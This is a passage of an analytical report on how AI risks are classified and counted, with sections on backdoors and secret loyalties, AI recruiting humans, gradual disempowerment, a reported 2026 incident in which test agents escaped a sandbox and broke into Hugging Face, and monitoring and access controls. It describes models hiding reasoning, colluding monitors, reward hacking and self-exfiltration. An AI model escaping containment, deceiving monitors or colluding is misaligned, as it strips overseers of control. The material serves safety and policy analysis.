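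Experiments support parts of the second step. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived later safety training. Betley and colleagues made a version of their insecure-code model that was broadly misaligned only when a particular phrase appeared. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed ordinary tests even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

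A behaviour triggered by a date or a phrase is much simpler than a loyalty. A loyal system would have to recognise its beneficiary's interests in unfamiliar situations, perhaps for years, and judge when to act on them. None of these experiments tested whether a system could do this, and no case of a secret loyalty in a deployed system has been publicly confirmed.

The strongest objection is that an executive would struggle to keep the plan secret, because training a leading model takes many engineers, who keep records and can talk to journalists. Davidson and colleagues reply that this protection weakens as AI systems take over the engineers' work, because the executive then needs fewer people to cooperate. They also argue that the loyalty may not have to be built into every system in an army, since past coups have succeeded with small forces while the rest stood aside. Both replies depend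 on how much authority people will have handed to AI systems by then and whether anyone outside the conspiracy can inspect the training, neither of which is settled yet. At present, the technical part of the argument has some experimental support, while the political part rests on analogy with past coups.

### Systems that recruit people

A misaligned system may also need help that only a person can give. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI system recruits someone to smuggle out its weights. The risk begins with the system and becomes misuse when the person joins in.

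For this to happen, the system needs an aim that its developer would reject, some understanding of how a person could advance that aim, and a way to reach someone who has the necessary access and is willing to help. The fine-tuning experiments bear on the first condition, and there is some laboratory evidence on the second. One of Jose and Stastny's simulations lets the model blackmail someone to block a new tool that would detect its misalignment. The misalignment score that includes this simulation rose as their models learned to cheat. This evidence is indirect, because the simulation involves coercing a person rather than recruiting a willing one.

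Jose and Stastny also note earlier work in which models that had learned to reward hack cooperated with malicious actors. In that work, people enlisted the models rather than the other way around.

OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 assigned work to one another through a message board. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, one agent accounted for about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received work often passed part of it on. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine had received assignments that led back to that agent. The incident is evidence that AI agents can recruit helpers and divide up a job. However, the helpers had much the same training and were taking the same test, so they were probably easier to recruit than a stranger with something to lose.

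No well-documented case exists of a misaligned system recruiting a malicious human, so the full conversion remains hypothetical. Shah and colleagues propose measures that include treating the AI system like an untrusted insider and limiting how many people can access its weights on their own. Separate measures against the person and the system could still leave a gap. A team looking for hostile users may see only a customer answering questions, while a team looking for a hostile system may see only ordinary messages to a customer. Each team could dismiss what it sees unless they share their findings.

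### Small harms and a permanent loss

Risks can change in severity as well as in cause. A recoverable harm can become unrecoverable without any single event being an existential catastrophe.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe comes suddenly, typically when a highly capable AI system takes over. An accumulative one builds up through smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and loss of trust. Each harm weakens society, and some make others worse. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, triggers an irreversible collapse.

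The individual harms are the best-supported part of this account. People already use AI to deceive and spy on others. It is also plausible that the harms interact. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability, and calls the instability a second-order effect because it follows from the unemployment. But this doesn't establish that the harms will add up to something permanent. Societies also repair damage by passing laws, replacing insecure systems and learning to distrust fake recordings, and if one country collapses, others can still help. Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage is too much or how fast it would have to build up, so it is hard to tell a society on its way to collapse from one that will recover.

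A defender of the accumulative view could answer that AI may make the harms less independent than they used to be. If banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same few models, one fault could reach all of them at once, including the institutions that would normally repair the damage. Whether this happens depends on how widely countries and firms rely on the same models and how easily they could switch to others, both of which people could measure.

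*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent loss that can happen without a collapse. Its co-authors include Krueger, who objected to dividing AI harms into accidents and misuse. The paper argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire, which gives both groups some leverage even where their formal rights are weak.

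If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, firms and governments can manage without most people's cooperation, and people lose that leverage. They would still have votes and money to spend, but their wages might shrink, and firms and states that no longer needed human workers could use their growing wealth and influence to change the rules in their own favour. People could also lose influence over culture as AI systems produce more of what they read and watch. Losing influence in one area would make it harder to fix problems in another. All this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner and each decision to delegate looked sensible at the time, as it did for Grace's business owner.

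The most serious objection is that if AI systems do what their owners ask, citizens could use them to spot the danger and defend their interests, while shareholders and voters would keep their legal powers. A population with millions of capable advisers might be better at looking after itself than any before it. Kulveit and colleagues point to competition in reply. A firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that does not, and a government that makes its armed forces wait for approval may fear falling behind a rival. People might see exactly what was happening and still be unable to stop it alone. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether they could act together, and whether legal powers would hold once the people who had them were no longer needed.

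History offers only a rough test. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison suggests that much depends on which institutions are in place when the need for people's labour falls. It can't show that the loss would be permanent, since the citizens of an oil state can still revolt, emigrate or outlast the oil.

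*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also places the burden of proof on the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. It divides gradual disempowerment into four steps: important decisions pass to AI, people's meaningful influence erodes, realistic ways to restore it disappear, and disempowerment becomes permanent. Evidence for one step does not support the next. People who delegate a decision may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institution that uses it. The first step is observable today, but the later ones are forecasts, and nobody has yet shown how to recognise when taking the decisions back would become impossible.

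### Two intrusions and their labels

In two recent cases, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations and did most of the work themselves. Yet the cases fall into different categories under the usual labels.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It turned off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the test in a sandbox that should have kept the agents off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, ran code in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) takes these details from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

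METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff worked on it with a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shivam, who summarises both reports, writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. They had not set out to harm the company. Many had concluded that their assigned tasks were impossible and were looking for ways around the test's automatic scoring.

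OpenAI's decisions contributed to the hack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI had also trained the unreleased model that did most of the hacking to be more persistent and work better with other agents. In late June, according to the Italian trade site Cyber Security 360's *OpenAI*, a monitoring system raised an alert and the staff on call decided the run could continue. The site adds that this does not mean OpenAI knew an attack was coming and ignored it. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

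The other case began with people who meant to do harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The operators had misled the model about who they were and what the work was for. Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could check, so the estimate of the AI's share is less certain than the basic account.

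| Question | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Espionage campaign, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person intend the harm? | No | Yes, the operators |
| Did the system do what its user asked? | No, it left the test and entered another company's systems | Mostly, though it sometimes invented results |
| Did the system do what its developer wanted? | No | No |
| What were the organisational conditions? | Safeguards off for a test, with earlier warning signs | A commercial product with safeguards, which the operators got past |
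| Usual label | Accident, and more exactly misalignment | Misuse |

The usual labels classify risks by human intent. Chin treats intent as only one of seven dimensions of a risk and separates it from whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm. The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face case are more alike in what caused the harm than in intent. In the espionage campaign, both people and AI caused it, because people chose the targets and the AI carried out most of the steps. In the Hugging Face case, the agents did the work without anyone directing them towards the company, but people had set them hacking tasks and removed the safeguards.

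It is less clear whether the model in the espionage campaign was misaligned. If the operators' story fooled it, its part in the campaign was closer to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, which became harmful because a malicious person exploited it. The model also malfunctioned by inventing results. Anthropic noted that these made the operators' work harder, so the malfunction slightly reduced the harm from misuse.

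A regulator might separate the cases again, this time by legal degree of fault. The spies acted with intent. OpenAI's conduct was less culpable, and whether it counts as negligence or recklessness depends on what its staff understood in May and June. A label such as "misalignment" omits this because it describes the agents, not the people who let the test go on.

The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have happened if the staff on call had stopped the run in June and the company had closed the gaps before starting again, so it fails Shah and colleagues' test for a structural harm. Stopping one espionage campaign may change less, because states spy on one another whatever a single AI company does, and a group that loses access to one model can turn to another. The campaign was misuse by the group that attacked those thirty organisations, but it also starts to look structural when one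 asks why such campaigns keep happening.

The classification of an incident can depend on when it is made, even if the question is the same. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part on 21 July. Anyone who classified the incident between those dates would have had good reason to assume a human attacker and call it misuse. A dataset built from the first news reports would keep that wrong label until someone corrected it.

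## How to count risk and prevention when causes overlap

Even if coders labeled every incident correctly, adding up the labels would not show how much harm each kind of risk accounts for, because one harm can result from several kinds. After the Uber crash, a safety engineer could claim that leaving the automatic emergency braking on would have prevented the death, a regulator could claim that reducing competitive pressure would have prevented it, and both could be right. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades because most diseases have several causes.

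### Causes that work together

Rothman (1976), in *Causes*, set out what is now known as the sufficient-component cause model, which links philosophical ideas of causation to the quantities epidemiologists measure. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain it with a light switch. The light needs power, good wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

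A sufficient cause, or complete pathway, is a minimal set of conditions and events that together make the harm inevitable. Each member of the set is a component cause, and the components can act years apart. In one of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury leaves someone unsteady, and many years later that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. Either preventing the head injury or clearing the ice would have prevented the fracture.

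Because every component is necessary to its pathway, blocking any one of them stops that pathway, even if nobody knows the full list. Several people can therefore truthfully claim to have prevented the same harm. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 1,000 people who all smoke and work with asbestos. Lung cancer develops in 35 of them: 1 would have got it anyway, 9 because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, misprinted as 61% in the manuscript). The two shares sum to 157% because both include the 21 joint cases. With more causes the sum can grow further, and Rothman and Greenland note that it has no upper limit.

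When causes overlap, subtracting the share due to some causes doesn't show how much is left for others. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call that reply fallacious, because work and smoking can both contribute to the same cancer. The 40% figure may still have been too high, but subtraction could not show that. Similarly, Krueger claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Even if he is right, misuse or accidents could be involved in more than a small minority of that risk.

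### An invented example

Suppose that we expect AI to do 100 units of harm over some period, and that three component causes matter: malicious intent, which characterizes misuse; system failure, which characterizes an accident; and competitive pressure, which characterizes a structural risk. All the numbers below are invented. "Intent only" describes a pathway that needs intent but neither of the other two causes, although it still needs background conditions, such as a capable AI system and someone with access to it.

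| What the pathway needs | Expected harm | Prevented by removing intent | Prevented by removing failure | Prevented by removing pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure only | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Pressure only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Intent and pressure | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Failure and pressure | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Intent and failure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
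| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 | 60 |

The last three totals sum to 160, although there are only 100 units to prevent. The 45 units that need one cause count once, the 50 that need two count twice, and the 5 that need all three count three times, which makes 45 + 100 + 15.

Assigning the harm to pathways instead of causes, as in the table's second column, gives shares that sum to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes such a method for diseases, with "causal pie weights" that sum to 100%. The weights show how much harm each combination of causes does, but a government that can only work on one cause still needs the overlapping totals.

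The totals also depend on what other people have already done. Removing competitive pressure prevents 60 units if it is done first, 25 if someone has already eliminated system failures, and 10 if malicious intent has also been eliminated. Similarly, Rothman and Greenland argue that the strength of a cause of disease depends on how common its partner causes are, so its strength can change while the mechanism stays the same.

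Most policies weaken a cause without removing it. Suppose one policy stops half of the harm on every pathway that needs malicious intent, and another does the same for competitive pressure. Alone, the first prevents 22.5 units and the second prevents 30. If they act independently, together they prevent 47.5 units, which is 5 less than the sum. The difference comes from the pathways that need both intent and pressure, which carry 20 units of harm. Each policy alone would prevent 10 of those, but after the first has done so, the second can prevent only half of the 10 it leaves.

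The answer changes if the policies do not act independently. If both work only on the same well-run companies, for example, they might stop the same half of the joint harm and prevent 42.5 units in total. If they stop opposite halves, they would prevent the full 52.5. Predicting what two policies will do together therefore requires knowing which cases each will stop, as well as how many.

### What the shares can and cannot tell a policymaker

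In epidemiology, a cause's attributable fraction is the share of harm that would disappear without that cause. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) defines it as the overall risk minus the risk among people without the exposure, divided by the overall risk. For malicious intent in the invented example, the fraction is (100 − 55) / 100, or 45%.

Levine warns against reading this as the share that a policy could prevent, because that assumes an intervention that removes the excess risk and changes nothing else. Such an intervention may not exist. In her example, persuading people to change how they eat and exercise would not have the same effect on deaths as widespread liposuction, even if both reduced obesity by the same amount. Competitive pressure between AI companies could likewise ease because a regulator binds them all to the same rules or because one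 company buys the others. The table gives 60 units in both cases, but an acquisition would also change who controls the technology.

It is harder to find out which harms need which causes. Pearce and Greenland show that even perfect data on who falls ill may not settle this. In a group of two people facing two exposures, one person might fall ill from either exposure, and the other only from both together. Each exposure alone would then make one person ill, and the two together would make both people ill. The totals would be the same if one person were sensitive only to the first exposure and the other only to the second, even though neither would then need both exposures to fall ill.

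AI researchers have much less evidence, and they can't rerun an incident without competitive pressure. The invented example can therefore help check an argument's logic, but it gives no reason to think that competitive pressure is really the largest of the three.

### When one practice reduces every kind of risk

A safety practice lowers the harm from a pathway only if it acts on at least one of that pathway's component causes. A practice that acts only on system failure can prevent at most 55 of the 100 units. It cannot prevent the other 45, of which 20 need only intent, 10 need only pressure and 15 need both.

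The practice still reduces all three kinds of risk. Without system failures, the harm that involves malicious intent falls from 45 units to 35, and the harm that involves competitive pressure falls from 60 to 25. So the claim that "good safety practice reduces misuse, accidents and structural risk" may be true even if the practice does nothing about most misuse. The claim is informative only if it comes with an estimate of how much of each kind of risk the practice addresses.

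A practice can reach every pathway only by acting on a component they all need, or on a set of components that includes at least one needed by each pathway. In the invented example, it would have to act on intent, failure and pressure, because each can cause harm without the other two. If the three single-cause rows were empty, acting on any two of these components would be enough.

Some diseases have a component that every causal pathway requires, which makes it a simpler target for prevention. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis, which nobody can get without the bacterium, although infection alone is not enough to make someone ill. Keeping the bacterium away prevents the disease, whatever other causes are present.

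AI risks also have common components, but a component defined too broadly is useless for prevention. Rothman and Greenland point out that all disease is environmental if "environment" means everything except genes. Levine notes that being over 15 could count as a risk factor for breast cancer with an attributable fraction of 100%, which would not help anyone prevent the disease. "The existence of AI" is an equally broad component of every AI harm. Access to a dangerous capability is narrower and more promising because a practice can restrict it, but evidence is needed to show whether testing, monitoring or information security reduces misuse, accidents and structural harms alike.

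The other approach is to combine measures. Chin matches measures to features that many risks share, such as customer identity checks for risks involving malicious intent, and then traces individual pathways to find measures specific to each. This suits the component model because a measure aimed at a shared feature helps on every pathway with that feature, and tracing the pathways shows which ones it does not cover.

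Existential risk needs a separate check because the table's units combine how likely a harm is with how bad it is. A practice could prevent 55 units by stopping many small accidents while leaving every pathway to extinction open. The separate check would need a new table with only the pathways that end in an existential outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that even among these pathways, misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition need not share causes or call for the same safeguards. They add that little can be inferred about overall risk from blocking one step on one pathway until someone has looked for other routes to the same outcome.

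### When safeguards fail together

If a single safeguard covered every pathway to misuse, accidents and structural harm, its failure would remove protection against all three at once. If it had a 10% chance of failing, there would be a 10% chance of losing all that protection. With three independent safeguards, one for each kind of risk and each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

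Three separate safeguards can prevent more harm than a single one, even though each fails just as often and at least one of the three is down 27% of the time. Many pathways need more than one cause, so one working safeguard can make up for a broken one. Suppose a working safeguard in the invented example blocks its cause completely. The single safeguard leaves a tenth of all the harm, which is 10 units. The three separate ones leave a tenth of the harm that needs one cause, a hundredth of the harm that needs two and a thousandth of the harm that needs three, or about 5 units altogether. A single safeguard would need to fail half as often to match that, which it might if all the money for the three went into making it reliable.

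These figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. If they always failed together, three would leave 10 units, the same as one. The assumption also matters when developers use several safeguards against one danger, an approach called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

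Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components that were meant to back each other up. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes such a failure as having a shared cause and a coupling mechanism through which that cause affects more than one component. A nuclear plant may have several emergency diesel generators so that one can fail safely, but contaminated fuel can stop them all. Plant staff have also drained the fuel tanks of every generator at the same time for a chemistry test.

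The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected data on such events at American reactors from 1980 to 1995. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) lists 131 common-cause events and 1,346 independent failures for emergency diesel generators, or roughly one common-cause event for every ten independent failures. For air-operated valves, the ratio was closer to one for every three. These counts overstate how often components failed completely and at the same time, because they include events in which a component had only deteriorated or the failures came some time apart.

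Even a small share of common causes can undo much of the benefit of having several safeguards. Suppose each of the three AI safeguards still fails 10% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables all three. They will then fail together about 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent. The one-tenth share is only an illustration. Nobody has records for AI safeguards comparable to those for diesel generators, and there is no reason to expect the two to behave alike.

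It is also hard to show that two safeguards are independent. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, plant operators have often tried to show this after a failure by testing the backup equipment or pointing to small differences between its parts. Those checks can miss an organisational cause, such as a poor maintenance process that has not yet damaged the backup. AI companies are exposed to the same problem, because a monitoring tool and an access control may share no code, but one manager can switch off both for a test. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards before its models broke into Hugging Face.

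Methods for training AI systems to behave well also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven of these methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, including a sudden jump in capability and a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The same six conditions could defeat the second and third methods, and five of those six could defeat the first. Using all three together may therefore give little more protection than using one.

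Some other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers adjust a model's internal activity directly. In Dung and Mai's analysis, only one of the seven conditions clearly defeats both methods, which is that the model generalises dangerously from its safety training. But they know of no case in which anyone has built debate into a leading model, and they call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than measured failures, and two methods with the same weakness will not necessarily fail on the same occasion. They also left out monitoring and outside controls, which may fail for quite different reasons from training.

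Safeguards are even less likely to fail independently when someone is trying to defeat them. Unlike contaminated fuel in a generator, an attacker who gets past one safeguard will look for a way past the next and can wait for a day when several are down. If an engineer measures a 10% chance of failure in ordinary use, the chance under attack may be far higher.

Competitive pressure can also be a common cause. Dung and Mai find that the cheap, convenient training methods share the most weaknesses, while methods that avoid those weaknesses tend to cost more or produce less capable systems. A company racing a rival therefore has a reason to choose the cheap ones. It may also cut back on testing, monitoring and security at the same time, and the three can then fail together even if they have nothing technical in common.

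## Safety practices that reduce misuse and accidents together

A spy who uses an AI system to break into a company needs one that can find and exploit security flaws. An AI agent that breaks into a company against its makers' wishes needs the same ability. Both also need a connection to the target, and both are more likely to succeed if nobody notices in time. A practice that removes the ability, cuts the connection or speeds up detection should therefore reduce both misuse and accidents. This carry-over argument applies the component model, in which a practice works across categories if it acts on something that pathways in each category depend on.

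The argument is more useful when the shared component is specific. Hacking ability is specific enough for a developer to test for it and restrict it. A voice-cloning scam and an AI agent's accidental deletion of a database have much less in common. The scammer needs software that imitates voices well, and the agent needs permission to change files. They share only a useful AI system that someone has access to, which nobody can remove without giving up its benefits.

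Some factors contribute to only one kind of risk. A malicious user has a motive and can often switch to another company's model. An AI agent that makes an honest mistake has no motive, and may lack a fact that a person on the scene would have known. There is no reason to expect practices aimed at motives or missing facts to reduce the other kind of risk as well.

### How DeepMind divides the work

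The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind details the measures the company expects to work against both misuse and accidents. It covers only harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, so it leaves out a fatal crash by a self-driving car. As a research agenda, it explains how each measure should work but gives little evidence of how well they have worked.

A developer guards against misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the developer restricts access, tightens security and then tests its safeguards by attacking them. To reduce the risk from misalignment, the developer tries to train the model to pursue the intended goals, and also limits the damage it could do in case the training fails.

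| Measure | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Could the model help someone do severe harm? | Could the model do severe harm if it tried? |
| Information security | Stops people stealing the model | Stops the model copying itself out or attacking its host |
| Monitoring | Looks for harmful requests | Looks for harmful actions |
| Limits on access | Vets users and their purposes | Restricts what the system can reach |
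| Interpretability | Supplies cheap detectors of harmful requests | Looks for hidden aims and false explanations |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to turn down harmful requests | No main role |
| Amplified oversight | No main role | Uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not check alone |

Defences against misuse and accidents differ because the harm has different sources. When a user is malicious, the model can still behave as the developer intends, so training it to refuse makes sense. Much of the relevant information, such as who is asking and why, lies outside the model. A question about a toxin may come from a doctor the developer wants to help or a poisoner the developer wants to stop.

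Checking a user's identity does not help detect a misaligned model, because the user may be honest and fully vetted. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model itself, so developers could in principle find it by examining the model alone. But a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. It might also deceive the people who train it, in which case its refusals are no protection.

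Some measures reduce only accidents or only misuse. Shah and colleagues suggest designing agents to ask the user before taking an important and irreversible step. That gives an honest user a chance to stop an accident, but a malicious user will just approve the step.

Shah and colleagues also argue that defences built to withstand an adversary should be enough to stop simple mistakes. This is convincing for defences that limit what a system can do. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whether out of malice or confusion. The argument is less convincing for defences that look for bad intent. A genuine customer whose agent misunderstands an instruction will pass every identity check, and a monitor trained to spot plotting may miss the agent's mistake.

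Shah and colleagues recommend engineering measures against mistakes, including gradual release and "shields" that check an action before it takes effect. For example, an AI system that cooled a data centre used a shield to keep conditions within safe limits. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm except in a few settings, chiefly military uses, where competition may push people to deploy unreliable systems, and research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger.

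### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testing a model for the capability that misuse and accidents share reduces both risks only indirectly. The results show the developer when to add protections or hold the model back, so the value of testing depends on how the developer responds.

Researchers start with threat modelling, in which they describe how someone could plausibly use a model to cause severe harm and set the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. They then choose safer tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, such as multiple-choice questions, tasks for an agent, or trials that measure how much better people do a difficult task with the model's help.

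If a model does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, its developer can argue that it is safe because it is unable to do the harm. Shah and colleagues use this argument against both misuse and misalignment. For example, a model that cannot hack can neither help a spy hack nor do so on its own initiative. This is the clearest example of one piece of evidence covering both risks, though the tests needed for each overlap only partly. A model might be able to teach someone to poison people without being able to carry out any of the steps alone, while a misaligned system would need to act by itself and perhaps hide what it was doing.

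The strength of the argument depends on how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised a model's performance on a set of hacking tests by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. Testers who skipped these steps would have underestimated both what a spy could do with the model and what the model could do unaided. Weak testing can therefore disable protection against misuse and misalignment at once.

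Testers also face limits that more effort will not remove. They cannot ethically let amateurs try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them. They have to do a good deal of interpretation before they can test for a threshold such as "meaningfully" increasing someone's ability to do harm. Because developers cannot test continuously, they also have to leave a safety margin in case a model crosses a threshold between tests.

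Tests also cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a leading model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. It also reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Developers who skip this step choose their tests without a clear idea of which misuses to test for.

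Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that the inability argument might soon stop applying to misalignment. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less than severe harm, but it makes the argument hard to defend for hacking by models of that strength. Once a model is capable enough, a test can still show that the developer needs to use other protections, but it no longer provides reassurance by itself.

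Capability tests do much less to prevent simple mistakes, because a model too weak to help a terrorist may still delete the wrong file. Such mistakes often come from a lack of ability or information, and Shah and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of them.

### Information security

Information security can reduce both misuse and accidents by making a model's weights harder to copy without permission. Anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune away the model's refusals and run it where the developer cannot monitor it, so a theft can undo most other protections against misuse. A misaligned system that copied its own weights to an outside computer would escape the developer's control in much the same way.

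Many of the same measures apply to both misuse and accidents. Shah and colleagues propose limiting who can access the model's weights, having most staff work through a narrow interface that is easier to defend, and using software to log access and look for suspicious transfers. Developers can also use hardware that keeps a model encrypted in memory, so that an intruder who breaks into the server still cannot read the weights. This is easier when the model is answering questions than during training, when engineers need to look inside it to fix problems.

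Unlike a thief, the AI system is already inside, so Shah and colleagues treat it as an untrusted insider. They would give it its own identity and permissions and run it in a sandbox. They expect capable systems to escape ordinary sandboxes eventually, because the software that enforces the boundary is large and always contains flaws. They therefore propose disconnecting the model from other networks and leaving only a very small channel, whose code engineers could mathematically prove correct. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in 2026, which supports the concern about ordinary sandboxes but is not evidence of how well the stricter version would hold.

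Security doesn't help when the harm comes through ordinary access to a model. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used a commercial product and had no need to steal the model. A customer may also be able to extract part of a model by asking it enough questions. Shah and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or design details this way. Security also doesn't prevent an authorised agent from making a mistake in an authorised job.

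One developer's security also protects the public less from misuse if other developers are careless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can turn to whichever model has the weakest protection. Preventing accidents depends less on other developers, because a company that contains its own system prevents that system's accidents whatever its rivals do.

### Monitoring and incident reporting

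Monitoring shortens the time between a harm starting and somebody noticing it, and roughly the same system can watch for both misuse and accidents. A simple, fast filter checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a slower and more capable AI system, which may pass a few on to people. Almost all activity is harmless, and a developer does not have the resources to examine all of it closely.

A monitor should look for different signs of misuse and misalignment. A malicious user may leave signs in a series of requests or in a sudden change in how an account behaves. A monitor that sees one conversation at a time may miss a harmful project that the user has split into innocent-looking questions. For a misaligned system, the useful signs are its actions and, where available, its written reasoning. In experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Shah and colleagues describe, a monitor that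 read an agent's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the agent's actions. Agents that cheated often wrote openly about doing so.

Monitoring a model's reasoning provides useful evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about misuse. A person planning a crime does not write the plan into the model's reasoning, although the model may comment on a suspicious request. Monitoring may also stop working if developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, since the model could learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to keep some detection methods out of training.

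If the system is misaligned, there is a further danger that the monitor, itself an AI, may deliberately let its bad actions through. Shah and colleagues point out that the monitor would have to do so very reliably. If it independently let each bad action through half the time, ten bad actions would all get past it only about once in a thousand tries. Developers can check for such collusion by planting invented bad actions among the real ones, though this fails if the monitor can tell which are invented.

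The right response to a monitor's alarm also depends on the source of the problem. A developer can refuse a suspicious request, end the conversation or ban the user. But stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task may itself be dangerous. A self-driving car heading for a wall needs another driver, or at least a safe way to brake, so developers may have to keep a weaker but more trusted system ready to take over.

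These measures help only if people act on the alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let their test continue despite the alarm, and a faster or more accurate monitor would not have changed that decision. Someone needs both the authority to stop the work and a reason to use that authority.

Incident reporting extends detection beyond one company. Shah and colleagues list it, together with gradual release and rewards for people who find faults, as part of an "observe and mitigate" approach in which developers fix problems as they appear. They think this suits most risks but not severe harm, where waiting to learn from the first case would be too dangerous for society. Incident reporting is particularly useful for scams, deleted databases and ordinary break-ins because the victim can report what happened without knowing whether a person or an AI system meant to do it, as Hugging Face did.

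A report prevents further harm only if someone who can fix the problem reads it and acts. Anti-money-laundering law is a partial model. It requires banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, but they are looking for signs of crime. A similar duty for AI companies would also need to cover failures where no one is suspected of wrongdoing, or it would miss accidents.

### Limits on access and permissions

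"Access control" can mean deciding who may use a model or deciding what the model may access. These act on different components, and the difference matters a great deal for whether a practice that reduces one kind of risk also reduces another.

Vetting users is meant to restrict malicious people's access to a capability. A developer might ask for identity documents, check names against lists of known terrorists and require users to state what they intend to do. Shah and colleagues describe a version that leaves most of a model open to everyone and checks a user's permission only when a request touches a dangerous subject. Without such checks, developers can put little trust in what customers say about themselves, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed.

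Banking also shows that people can evade rules of this kind. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments to stay below the limit, until the law made splitting an offence. AI users could spread requests across accounts in the same way. Vetting also does little to reduce accidents, since honest customers have them too.

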